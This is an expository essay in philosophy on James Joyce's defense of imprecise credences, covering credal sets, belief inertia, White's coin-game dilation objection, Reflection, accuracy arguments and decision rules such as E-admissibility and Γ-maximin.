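# Joyce's defense of imprecise credences: the argument, the objections and its use in debates about the long-term future

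## Representing belief by a set of probability functions

Philosophers who study uncertainty usually treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Under Bayesianism, the standard theory, a rational person has a precise credence in each proposition, meaning exactly one number. On a rival view, some evidence is too thin or too conflicting to warrant any single number, and the right response is an imprecise credence, which only a range or set of numbers can represent. Some philosophers call precise credences sharp and imprecise ones mushy.

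James M. Joyce argued for the rival view in "A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making", published in *Philosophical Perspectives* 24 (2010), pages 281–323; some writers date the paper to 2011. He was responding to Roger White, who had described a game with a painted coin in which new evidence makes imprecise credences less definite however the coin lands, and to critics who objected that such credences give no sound guidance on how to act. Joyce's answers to both objections depend on what an imprecise credence is and why anyone should have one.

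### One function, and how it learns

In the standard model, a single probability function, p, represents everything a person believes. It gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1, and it gives 1 to whatever must be true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y).

Learning follows a rule called conditionalization. After someone learns E, and nothing else, the new probability of X is the old probability of X given E:

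p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

Suppose a person has credence 0.4 that the barometer will fall, and 0.3 that it will fall and rain will follow. If they see it fall, their credence in rain should become 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Representing belief by a single probability function requires very exact credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why a credence that global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. A Bayesian can answer that people have limited powers of introspection and that the single number is an ideal to aim at. Joyce disagrees that it is the ideal, because even someone with perfect introspection and unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on a number that the evidence does not support.

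### The argument from evidence

In a 2005 paper, Joyce used an example with eleven urns to argue for representing belief by a set of probability functions. The urns are numbered 0 to 10, and urn i holds ten balls, i of them black. How confident should you be that a ball drawn from one of the urns will be black?

If you know that the urn is number 5, the answer is 1/2. If you know that someone picked the urn at random from the eleven, the answer is also 1/2, because that is the average of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If you know nothing about which urn it is or how it was chosen, Joyce holds that your credence should cover the whole range from 0 to 1, though many people would still say 1/2.

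The first two cases differ even though the credence in drawing a black ball is 1/2 in both. Suppose the first ball is black and is put back before a second draw. With urn 5, the credence that the second ball will be black stays at 1/2. With the random urn, it rises to 0.7, since the first ball probably came from an urn with many black balls. The single-function model can represent this difference, because the two functions have different conditional probabilities. But it has difficulty with total ignorance. A person who spreads belief evenly over the eleven urns because they have no information has the same function as a person who knows that the urn was selected at random. The model therefore gives them the same beliefs, although their evidence is quite different.

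Joyce objects that the ignorant person who settles on 1/2 is "acting as if he has some reason to rule out" the other chances (quoted in Schoenfield 2017, *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*). The usual defense of 1/2 is the principle of indifference, the rule that you should divide credence equally among possibilities when you have no reason to favor any. But the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, gives the example of an urn of marbles whose colors you don't know. Your credence in black is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into black and not black, but 1/11 if you divide them by the eleven basic color words of English. Joyce thinks that even a principled way of choosing the division would not help, because the mistake is ending up with a precise number at all.

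The version of the argument in the 2010 paper seems better. If you don't know a coin's bias and spread your belief evenly over every possible bias, your probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2. You must also treat every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. The probability of fewer than seventeen heads is then exactly 17/101, which exceeds the chance of rolling a one with a fair die by 1/606. So you would have to regard it as a mistake to bet on rolling a one instead of on getting fewer than seventeen heads. Joyce asks, on page 284, whether you really know enough to conclude that. Any other single distribution over the biases would give an equally exact figure. Joyce writes on page 285 that precise credences "always commit a believer to extremely definite beliefs about repeated events".

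### The committee

Joyce replaces the single probability function with a set of probability functions, called a credal set or representor, which together represent a person's whole state of belief. Joyce pictures the set as a committee whose members each have precise opinions about everything. Only the opinions that all members share count as the person's definite beliefs. If every function in the set makes rain more likely than snow, the person is more confident of rain. If only some do, there is no fact about which of the two the person finds more likely. The person responds to new evidence by conditionalizing each function separately.

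Precise credence survives as a special case. For urn 5 every function in the set gives 1/2 to black, so the credence is 1/2.

Joyce describes the functions in the set as those "that the believer takes to be compatible with her total evidence" (p. 288). White had proposed a stricter reading, on which only known chances warrant a precise credence, and otherwise the credence must cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Joyce rejects this with a counterexample, which Vallinder reconstructs. An urn contains coins of unknown bias, but for each coin with chance α of heads there is another with chance 1 − α. Someone draws one coin at random. Its chance of heads could be anything, but every function that respects the symmetry gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Joyce regards even a corrected version of White's principle as only the most extreme of the views open to a defender of imprecise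 credences.

A person makes judgments, such as that X is likelier than Y, that X and Y are independent, or that one act is better than another. The theorist represents these judgments with a credal set by requiring every probability function in the set to agree with them. In a passage on page 288, quoted in Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Joyce describes the set as "a highly formalized representation of her doxastic situation" ("doxastic" means concerning belief) and not a model of her psychology. Nobody has infinitely many probability functions in mind, and Joyce does not claim that anyone does.

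Elliott distinguishes two readings of credal sets in the recent literature. On one, a person's belief is vague, and each function is an admissible way of making it exact. On the other, only the set as a whole represents anything, and it represents the comparisons that all its functions share. Joyce's passage sounds more like the second, though Vallinder counts Joyce among the defenders of the first. Both readings keep the rule of unanimity, and the objections about learning that follow depend only on that rule.

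A proposition's spread is the set of values that the functions in the credal set give it. Spreads contain less information than the credal set itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The spread for blue runs from 0 to 2/3, and so does the spread for yellow. Those two ranges alone would allow a function that gives 0.1 to each, but no such function is in the set, because every function in it gives blue and yellow values that add up to 2/3. Spreads can also omit comparisons. With a coin of unknown bias, "the next four tosses are heads" and "the next five tosses are heads" can have the same spread, although every function in the set makes four heads more likely than five. Joyce's reply to White relies on this information that the set contains and the spreads leave out.

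### Belief inertia

The model has problems representing how we learn from evidence. Suppose that E is four times likelier if a hypothesis H is true than if it is false. Conditionalizing on E then multiplies the odds of H (its probability divided by the probability of not-H) by four. A function that gives H a probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. A function that starts at 0.9 moves to about 0.97. So a spread of 0.1 to 0.9 becomes about 0.31 to 0.97, and after ten independent pieces of such evidence even its lower end is above 0.99999.

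If the spread instead covers everything between 0 and 1, learning E still moves each function up, but a lower function always rises to the value it left. The function that started at 0.2 is now at 0.5, and the one that started at about 0.0025 is now at 0.01. The spread is exactly what it was before. Ten pieces of evidence make no difference either, because the set also contains a function that started at about one in a million and rises to 0.5. Belief inertia is this failure of a maximally imprecise credence to narrow, however much evidence arrives.

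Joyce accepted the problem. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, he replied, you won't learn it from the tosses, because "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance" (p. 291). Learning requires some prior view about the direction in which the data should change your beliefs, and a completely ignorant person has no definite view of this. The reply has some force for a single outlandish coin, but it is harder to accept after a long run of observations, when most people would say you are no longer ignorant.

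Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, presses this objection with an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. You have no idea which, so on Joyce's view your credence that all are green ranges from 0 to 1. Then someone draws four billion marbles, replacing each one, and every one is green. Your credence still ranges from 0 to 1, so you still cannot count as more confident than not that all the marbles are green.

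Another of Rinard's arguments does not involve learning. If you know that one urn contains a million marbles, all green but one, and you know nothing about the colors in a second urn, then surely you should be more confident of drawing green from the first. For that, every function in your set must give green from the second urn a probability below 0.999999. But a spread covering everything between 0 and 1, even without the endpoints, includes higher values. Joyce could reply that you are not definitely close to certain of drawing green from the second urn, since many functions in the set give it a low probability. Rinard wants the stronger result that you are definitely far from certain, which the full spread rules out.

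An obvious repair is to exclude the credences closest to 0 and 1. In Rinard's green-marble case, a range from 0.00001 to 0.99999 would narrow quickly, because ten green marbles in a row would raise even the lowest credence to about 0.99999. Joyce mentions a similar repair for the unknown coin, without endorsing it. The initial credence in heads must stay within limits short of 0 and 1, and every function must give some probability to every interval of possible biases.

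Vallinder proves that this does not work. The proof uses beta distributions over the coin's bias, which have two parameters, α and β. A probability function based on one of these distributions gives heads a probability of α/(α + β) before any tosses, and (α + y)/(α + β + n) after y heads in n tosses. The parameters α and β therefore act like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses.

If the limits are 0.1 and 0.9 and 500 of a thousand tosses land heads, the evidence points strongly to a fair coin. Yet the function with α = 5,500 and β = 1,000, which starts inside the limits at about 0.85, only falls to 6,000/7,500, or 0.8. Vallinder shows that for any value between the limits, some function in the set will end up there whatever the tosses were, so the initial range never shrinks.

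Vallinder then suggests that limiting the ratio between α and β would restore learning. This looks like a mistake, since the function just described has a ratio of only 5.5 to 1 and would be allowed under a limit of nine to one. Limiting the sum of α and β does work. If α + β may not exceed 10, a thousand tosses with 500 heads bring every function to between 0.495 and 0.505. But a state of ignorance gives no reason to choose 10, so the choice goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's original complaint against precise credences.

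Vallinder thinks this difficulty affects nearly everything we believe. A person's prior credal set encodes how she would respond to any evidence. If a credal set must contain every function compatible with the evidence, then the prior set must contain every function permissible before she has any evidence. Some constraints apply even then. If you learn that the chance of rain is 0.3, for example, every function should then give rain a probability of 0.3. But such constraints only fix what to believe given some further fact, and they leave open how likely that fact is. The prior spread is therefore maximal for every proposition that could be true or false.

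Learning an objective chance would narrow a maximally imprecise credence, but we seldom learn one directly. To infer the chance from a coin's symmetry, we must already know that, say, the time of day makes no difference, and our credence in that is maximally imprecise too. Likewise, to defer to an expert, we must already know that she is one. Vallinder concludes that our credence in any proposition must remain maximally imprecise unless our evidence logically entails that proposition or its negation.

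That would be a disaster for a theory of learning. It follows from requiring the set to contain *all* the functions compatible with the evidence and assuming that compatibility is objective. Imprecise credences alone do not imply it, and Vallinder agrees. Joyce's phrase about what the believer "takes to be compatible" leaves open whether compatibility is objective. One way to avoid the problem is to let people choose, within limits, how wide a prior set to start from. But a Bayesian who picks one precise prior can then ask why people may go beyond the evidence in choosing a set but not in choosing a single function.

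### Precise credences with doubts about them

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises the general question of what in the evidence fixes the exact endpoints of an imprecise credence. In an example due to the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that more toothpaste comes next? Any precise number looks arbitrary. But if the right credence is the range from 0.2 to 0.8, what in the evidence makes the upper end 0.8 and not 0.80001?

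The defender could say that several ranges are permissible, but someone who prefers precise credences can equally say that several numbers are. She could use the full range from 0 to 1 wherever chances are unknown, but then almost every uncertain belief would be maximally imprecise. Or she could weight the functions by how compatible each is with the evidence, so that the range has no sharp boundary. Vallinder finds weights a promising solution to inertia. Carr responds that a person's credences about which credences the evidence supports already play this role. With weights added, the set becomes an ordinary precise state of belief that includes some uncertainty about what it is rational to believe.

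Carr defends the view that a person with unclear evidence may have a precise credence that more toothpaste will follow while being unsure that this credence is the right one. Joyce asks whether your evidence really justifies the figure of 17/101. Carr answers that you may well doubt that it does, and that you can keep the number despite the doubt.

This achieves much of what Joyce wanted, since a person with a precise credence no longer has to pretend that the evidence picked it out. The view does not supply the number, and Carr says that it should not, because its purpose is to withhold judgment about which credences are rational. On what Carr calls the most conservative view of action, you should bet according to your credence in the outcome and not according to your doubts about that credence. So a person with a credence of 17/101 still has to prefer the coin to the die, while doubting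 that this preference is rational. Joyce's readers may feel that their original discomfort remains in another form. But Joyce's model does not settle where a range should end any better than Carr's view settles which number to choose.

### The conflict with accuracy

A different objection comes from Joyce's own work. Joyce is a leading defender of the view that credences are rational because of how they serve accuracy, or closeness to the truth. A credence of 0.9 in something true is more accurate than one of 0.6. In a passage Schoenfield quotes, Joyce writes that rules of evidence "have no independent normative status"; we should follow them because doing so is a way of pursuing accuracy. If that is right, there should be an accuracy-based reason for imprecise credences wherever the evidence requires them.

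Schoenfield argues that considerations of accuracy cannot justify Joyce's requirement of imprecise credences. In the example, you know only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce's view requires your credence in heads to be spread over that whole range. Suppose first that a number from 0 to 1 measures the accuracy of any state of belief, precise or imprecise, and that your imprecise state scores 0.7 if the coin lands heads. As a precise credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads goes continuously from 0 to 1. So some precise credence also scores 0.7 if the coin lands heads.

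The two scores must also be equal if the coin lands tails. If they differed, one state would be more accurate than the other for tails and equally accurate for heads, so it would dominate the other. Joyce cannot allow either state to be dominated, because on the imprecise view each state is required by some evidence. Some precise credence is therefore exactly as accurate as the imprecise one however the coin lands, and accuracy provides no reason to require the imprecise one.

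In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Accuracy arguments for precise credences rely on strictly proper scoring rules, under which anyone who calculates expected scores using her own credence will expect every other credence to score worse. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalize a theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that no scoring rule for imprecise credences is strictly proper. They conclude that Joyce cannot keep both the accuracy-based theory and the imprecise model. Joyce knows of the theorem and would give up the requirement that accuracy be a quantity.

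Schoenfield has a second argument that applies even then. The imprecise state gives the range 0.05 to 0.95 to both heads and tails. However the coin lands, it gives that range to one truth and one falsehood, so it should be equally accurate either way, as should a credence of 1/2. If the imprecise state were more accurate than 1/2 when the coin lands heads, it would therefore also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and it would dominate 1/2. Joyce cannot allow that, so the imprecise state is never more accurate than 1/2. Schoenfield expects people to resist the premise that accuracy depends only on the credences and the truth values. For a single toss, though, it is hard to see what else accuracy could depend on, because the range for heads determines the whole credal set.

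The same reasoning works in reverse, so the imprecise state is never less accurate than 1/2 either. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a coin known to be fair *requires* a credence of 1/2. Schoenfield infers that a defender of the accuracy-based theory should not permit imprecise credences in such cases. Once those credences are forbidden, there is no reason to protect them from domination, and the argument for the tie no longer applies. Schoenfield also doubts that credal sets describe a distinct state of mind, since their defenders have not agreed on a decision rule that would make people with imprecise credences act differently from people with precise ones.

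These results do not affect the view that a belief should fit the evidence whether or not this makes it more accurate. On that view, the examples of the urns and the hundred tosses support imprecise credences as well as they did before. But Joyce rejects that view, so he needs either a notion of accuracy to which Schoenfield's second argument does not apply or some reason for requiring a state of belief that is no more accurate than a precise one.

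## Why new evidence can make a belief less definite

Roger White's objection to imprecise credences uses a game. White has a fair coin and knows whether some proposition p is true, but you have no idea whether it is. He paints over both sides of the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes "p" on one side and "not-p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You know all of this. White tosses the coin and you see it land with "p" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

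If your credence in p covers the whole range from 0 to 1, Joyce's model requires your credence in heads to widen from exactly 1/2 to that whole range once you see that the coin shows "p". It would also have widened if the coin had shown "not-p". This is dilation, the widening of a credence when evidence arrives, whichever way that evidence turns out. An answer of 1/2 is tempting because the coin is fair and a label that you can't evaluate doesn't seem to tell you anything about how it landed. Pedersen and Wheeler write in *Demystifying Dilation* that Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. White's game later made it a topic for philosophers.

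### Five inconsistent propositions

Topey sets out White's argument as five propositions that cannot all be true:

1. Before the toss, your credence in p is the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2.
3. After the toss, your credence in heads is the same as your credence in p.
4. The toss does not change your credence in p.
5. The toss does not change your credence in heads.

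Joyce's view implies (1), and (2) follows from the coin's being fair. When you see "p", you learn that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, which gives (3). (4) looks right because a coin toss is no evidence about p. You could give up (4) and let your credence in p move to 1/2, but seeing "not-p" would have moved it to 1/2 as well, so you might as well have started at 1/2. White concludes that (1) is false, but Joyce keeps (1) and rejects (5).

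The mathematics is on Joyce's side, in the sense that conditionalization leaves no other option. Since p is a proposition here, write c for the probability function of one committee member, and x for the probability that this member gives to p. The coin shows "p" if it lands heads and p is true, or if it lands tails and p is false. Assume that the member treats the toss as independent of p. Then heads with a true p has probability x/2, and tails with a false p has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so:

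c(heads | p if and only if heads) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

The member's new probability for heads is x, its old probability for p. If the coin shows "not-p", the same calculation gives 1 − x. Topey points out that White's proof relies on the independence assumption without stating it, but the assumption is hard to dispute, since the truth of p does not affect how a fair coin lands.

Three members who give p probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respond like this:

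| Probability of p | Heads before the toss | Heads after "p" | Heads after "not-p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The values for heads are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after either label, but the member that gives 0.2 after one label gives 0.8 after the other. If you know nothing about p, the set has a member for every value of x, so the values for heads spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

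None of these members reasons badly. Someone who is 0.8 confident of p should be 0.8 confident that the side marked "p" is heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the committee to people who agree about the coin but disagree about p. Once they see the label, they reasonably disagree about the coin too. It also points out that your beliefs were partly imprecise before you saw the label. Every member gave heads 1/2, but their probabilities for "the coin lands heads and shows 'p'" already ranged from 0 to 1/2. Joyce calls dilation "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities" (p. 299).

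### Known chances and long records

White thinks this gets the evidence wrong. You know that the coin had a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and under David Lewis's Principal Principle, you should match your credence to a known chance. The principle doesn't apply when you have inadmissible evidence, meaning evidence about the outcome that overrides the chance. For example, if a reliable crystal ball shows the coin landing heads, your credence in heads should no longer be 1/2. White denies that a label you can't evaluate is evidence of this kind.

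Joyce thinks that the label may well be relevant to whether the coin landed heads, as Eva and Stern note in *Comparative Opinion Loss*. If p were "two and two make four", you could be certain on seeing "p" that the coin had landed heads. If you were only fairly confident of p, seeing "p" would be weaker evidence for heads. When you are ignorant about p, the label still bears on heads, but you don't know in which direction or how strongly. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, Joyce says that one event can be uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because they interact in an unknown way. The label is independent of heads only on a credence function that gives p exactly 1/2. So White's intuition that the label is irrelevant amounts to the judgment that p is as likely as not, and Joyce denies that you have any grounds for that judgment.

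White also appeals to repeated tosses. Suppose you play a hundred rounds, each with a new proposition that you know nothing about. You can be almost certain that roughly half the coins will land heads, so it seems odd to end every round with no view about whether that round's coin landed heads.

The committee model can explain why the belief becomes less definite. Suppose that 80 of the hundred propositions labeled "p" are true. On average, 40 of those 80 coins land heads and show "p", and the other 40 land tails and show "not-p". Of the 20 coins with a false p, 10 land heads and show "not-p", and 10 land tails and show "p". In total, 50 coins land heads, but these include 40 of the 50 coins showing "p" and only 10 of the 50 showing "not-p". If only 20 of the propositions were true, those last two figures would be swapped. Since you don't know how many are true, you can't infer from the overall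 figure of one half what fraction of the coins showing the same label as yours landed heads.

White's supporters could say that a known frequency for all the coins is a better guide than an unknown frequency for some of them. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability follows that policy by using the most precise estimate available. Pedersen and Wheeler report that the theory rules out dilation. But the policy conflicts with conditionalization, which White's supporters normally accept.

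### Reflection

A more formal objection relies on Reflection, the principle that you should now hold the attitude you know you will rationally hold after learning more. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984. It has exceptions, such as when you expect to forget things or reason badly later, but in the coin game you expect only to learn something and respond rationally. Before the toss, you know that your credence in heads will soon cover the whole range, whichever label you see, so by Reflection it should cover the whole range already. But that would mean disregarding your knowledge that the coin is fair, which White calls absurd.

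The argument also works with two people. Suppose an onlooker, Scott, knows the rules and sees the toss but can't read the label. He knows that you have all of his evidence and more, and that your credence in heads now covers the whole range. If people should defer to those who are better informed, Scott should give up his credence of 1/2, even though he has seen nothing that bears on how the coin landed.

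Joyce replies that you don't know in advance which attitude you will have, because there is "no single belief state for heads" that you will be in whatever you learn (p. 304). The two possible states are "complementary": the functions that give heads a high probability after "p" are those that initially gave p a high probability, while after "not-p" they are those that initially gave p a low one. Reflection therefore gives you no attitude to adopt now, and Scott has none to defer to because he can't tell which state you are in.

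The two later credal sets are different. Every function in the set gives heads the same probability as p after "p", and the same probability as not-p after "not-p". Each function also satisfies Reflection. For example, a function that gives p a probability of 0.8 will give heads 0.8 after "p" and 0.2 after "not-p". It treats the two results as equally likely, so the average is 0.5, which is its present probability for heads.

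### Topey's rejoinder

Topey accepts all of this and asks why it should matter. A function in a credal set is defined entirely by the numbers it assigns, so the two states can't differ only in *which* function gives heads 0.8. They differ in how heads relates to p. In one state you are certain that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, and in the other, if and only if p is false. Topey says that this affects how confident you would be of heads if you learned whether p is true, which is separate from how confident you are of heads now.

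Topey's example is a birthday party. Mark can't remember who was there, and his credence is 0.3 that Amanda was, 0.7 that Becky was and 0.7 that Carl was. Jill, who does remember, says that tomorrow she will tell him either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that the same is true of Amanda and Carl. Topey calculates that Mark's credence that Amanda was there will be 0.5 in either case. Mark's two possible belief states differ, since he would link Amanda's attendance to Becky's in one and to Carl's in the other, but surely he should move to 0.5 now, before Jill tells him anything.

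The example needs some repair. If the three friends came or stayed away independently, Mark can already infer from Jill's promise that Amanda did the same as at least one of the others. That brings his credence that Amanda came to about 0.43, and he can't then expect that whatever Jill says will raise it to 0.5. Topey's figure is right only if Mark thinks it exactly as likely that all three came as that none did. The coin game is a cleaner example. Someone with a precise credence of 1/2 in p will have a credence of 1/2 in heads after either label, although the two states link heads to p in opposite ways. Reflection clearly applies to that person. So Topey is right that this kind of difference doesn't stop Reflection from applying to precise credences.

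Topey also argues that Joyce's reply leads to an unacceptable conclusion. Joyce says that your attitude to heads after seeing "p" differs from your attitude to heads after seeing "not-p". After "p", your attitude to heads is the same as your attitude to p, and after "not-p", it is the same as your attitude to not-p. So your attitude to p after seeing "p" differs from your attitude to not-p after seeing "not-p". But the toss doesn't change what you think about p or not-p, and Joyce seems to agree (p. 297), so you must have had different attitudes to them before the toss. Yet you had the same evidence for each, namely none. Joyce must either allow the same evidence to support different attitudes or admit that the two later attitudes to heads are the same, in which case Reflection applies.

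A defender can accept that your attitudes to p and not-p differ but deny that this is absurd. You are equally confident of p and not-p only if every function in the set gives each of them 1/2, and most don't. You also aren't more confident of either one. The earlier distinction between ignorance and knowing that a coin is fair was meant to capture this. The set is still symmetric between the two propositions, because swapping p and not-p in every function would leave the set unchanged.

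Topey considers whether the attitudes might differ because p and not-p can't both be true. He rightly replies that heads and tails on a fair coin can't both be true either, yet your credences in them are identical. He finds it hard to see what other condition could explain the difference. But two attitudes seem to be the same when every function gives both propositions the same probability, and different otherwise. Every function does this for heads and tails on a fair coin. With a coin of unknown bias, every function also gives the same probability to heads on the first toss and heads on the second, though you know that the results may differ.

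This doesn't entirely save Joyce's reply. You can compare p with not-p function by function because both belong to one credal set. Heads after "p" and heads after "not-p" belong to two different sets, and you can pair their functions only by the probabilities they give to p. The defender must then say that the link with p is part of your attitude to heads when your credence is imprecise but not when it is precise. It may be better to question Reflection directly. Eva and Stern observe that the principle can be extended to imprecise credences in several ways, only some of which conflict with known chances in the coin game. A version that applies to each function separately avoids this conflict, but one that applies to spreads requires you to disregard what you know about a fair coin, which is a reason to doubt it.

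### Is the label irrelevant?

Pedersen and Wheeler think that Joyce and White "each have it half right". They build on Seidenfeld and Wasserman's result that dilation requires some credence functions in the set to treat the evidence and the proposition as positively correlated and others to treat them as negatively correlated. In the clearest case, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in a way you know nothing about. The probability that both land heads could be anything from 0, if the second toss always comes out opposite to the first, to 1/2, if it always matches. When you learn that the second toss landed heads, your credence that the first did widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler find this perfectly reasonable, because for all you know the tosses are connected.

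Pedersen and Wheeler think the coin game is different. In their version, a second coin of unknown bias takes the place of p, and someone tells you whether the two coins match. You know that neither coin influences the other. They separate two ideas that are equivalent for precise credences. Two events are completely stochastically independent if every function gives their conjunction the product of their probabilities. One event is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning whether it happened leaves the spread for the other unchanged. With sets of functions, A can be irrelevant to B while B is relevant to A. So you could agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin are not independent, and with White that the announcement should leave your credence in heads at 1/2.

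But a single credal set can't do this if you always conditionalize. Suppose a function gives heads 1/2 both before and after you see "p". Then, before you saw it, the function gave "heads and p" the same probability as "tails and not-p". Adding the probability of "tails and p" to each shows that it gave p the same probability as tails, which is 1/2. So if every function keeps heads at 1/2, every function gave p 1/2, and your credence in p was never imprecise. This argument doesn't assume that the toss is independent of p. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid the problem by constructing the joint probabilities one way to find how the announcement affects heads and another way to find how heads affects the announcement. That seems to abandon Joyce's idea that one set represents everything you believe.

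Hart and Titelbaum (2015), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a more psychological explanation. In the coin game you learn a biconditional, a statement of the form "X if and only if Y", and learning one has unintuitive effects even on precise credences. Someone with a precise credence of 0.8 in p should raise their credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.8 on seeing "p", which many people would also find strange. This probably explains some of the resistance to Joyce's answer. It can't cover every case of dilation, though, because in the example of the two connected tosses you learn only that a coin landed heads.

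### Changing the rule

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation: restricting which credal sets are reasonable, and changing the rule for updating them. The argument just given implies that, in the coin game, the restriction would have to exclude every set that is imprecise about p, which would concede White's point.

A different updating rule might leave your credence in heads alone. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* cites work by Grünwald and Halpern on when it is best to ignore new information and keep the prior probability. But if you ignored the label, your credence would be 1/2 in heads and 0 to 1 in p, even though you would know that either both are true or neither is. Other rules have odd results too. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng discuss contraction,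 the opposite of dilation, in which a credence becomes narrower whatever you learn. They think anyone who finds dilation unsettling should find contraction no less so. If you know your credence will become more definite whatever you learn, you could ask why it isn't more definite already.

### Losing opinions without credences

Eva and Stern show that the puzzle does not depend on sets of probability functions, or even on numbers. They assume only that people compare propositions in the form "I am at least as confident of X as of Y", and that they may decline to compare some propositions. You have a fair coin and a second coin, with a black side and a grey side, whose bias is unknown to you. You are equally confident of heads and tails, but you make no comparison between black and grey. After both coins are tossed, you will learn either that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the other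 landed black, or that it landed heads if and only if the other landed grey.

Their updating rule is that, after learning E, you are at least as confident of X as of Y if and only if you were already at least as confident of "E and X" as of "E and Y". If you learn "heads if and only if black" and remain equally confident of heads and tails, the rule implies that you were already equally confident of "heads and black" and "tails and grey". Adding "heads and grey" to both shows that you were equally confident of heads and grey, and adding "tails and black" instead shows that you were equally confident of black and tails. Since you were also equally confident of heads and tails, you were equally confident of black and grey, which contradicts the assumption that you made no comparison between them. So learning "heads if and only if black" must make you lose your opinion about how heads and tails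 compare, and learning "heads if and only if grey" would have the same effect.

Someone could reject the step in which a shared possibility is added to both sides, but Eva and Stern argue that this makes things worse. If you then insist on staying equally confident of heads and tails after learning the biconditional, you will lose that opinion when you learn only that the *other* coin landed grey. This is worse than White's game because the evidence there is at least partly about the fair coin.

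Eva and Stern see three serious responses. You could stop judging heads and tails equally likely at the start, despite what you know about the chances. You could judge black and grey equally likely. Or you could give up Reflection for comparisons, which is closest to Joyce's position. White would presumably judge black and grey equally likely, but Eva and Stern show that a general rule of this kind has bad consequences. If you know nothing about X and Y, the rule makes the four combinations of X and Y being true or false equally likely. Applied to the three possibilities "X", "Y without X" and "neither", it also makes X as likely as "Y without X". Together, these judgments make X no likelier than "X and Y", even though X could be true without Y. A milder view would permit you to judge black and grey equally likely without requiring it.

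Eva and Stern don't find any of the three options clearly compelling, and their result doesn't prove Joyce right about Reflection. But it does extend White's objection to more views. If people lose opinions in this way merely because they decline to compare black with grey, the coin game is a problem for anyone who thinks that suspending judgment differs from finding two possibilities equally likely, even if they don't represent belief by a set of probability functions.

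## Choosing when the probabilities disagree

A person with precise credences can choose by expected utility, the average of an act's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise. Here and below, we assume that you care only about money and value every dollar equally. If your credence in rain is 0.2, the bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80, and you should take it. But if your credence runs from 0.05 to 0.2, the bet is worth $6.80 according to one function in your set and minus $1.30 according to another.

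Joyce writes that you need a rule for choosing "when expected utility assessments are equivocal" (p. 311, quoted by Lennertz (2022), *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*). White and Elga both argue that no such rule is acceptable. If they are right, this is a serious problem for imprecise credences even if the evidence seems to call for them, because a theory of rational belief should fit with some theory of rational action.

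### Three rules

Chandler sets out the main candidate rules in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Under Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, an act is permissible if it maximizes expected utility according to at least one function in the set. Under maximality, an act is permissible unless a single alternative has higher expected utility according to every function. Under the worst-case rule, usually called Γ-maximin, you choose the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

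Suppose your probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and you can have 10 if H is true, 10 if H is false, or a sure 4. The expected utilities are:

| Option | H has probability 0.1 | H has probability 0.5 | H has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if H | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 if not-H | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

E-admissibility excludes the sure 4, because every function values at least one of the bets at 5 or more. Maximality permits all three options. Neither bet beats the sure 4 according to every function. The worst-case rule requires the sure 4, since each bet could be worth as little as 1.

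The three rules agree in easier cases. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that each rule rejects an option if another has greater expected utility under every probability in the set, and that each reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set has only one member. Because of the first point, a small change to the example removes part of the disagreement. If you can toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take, this fourth option has an expected utility of 5 under every probability in the set, so all three rules reject the sure 4.

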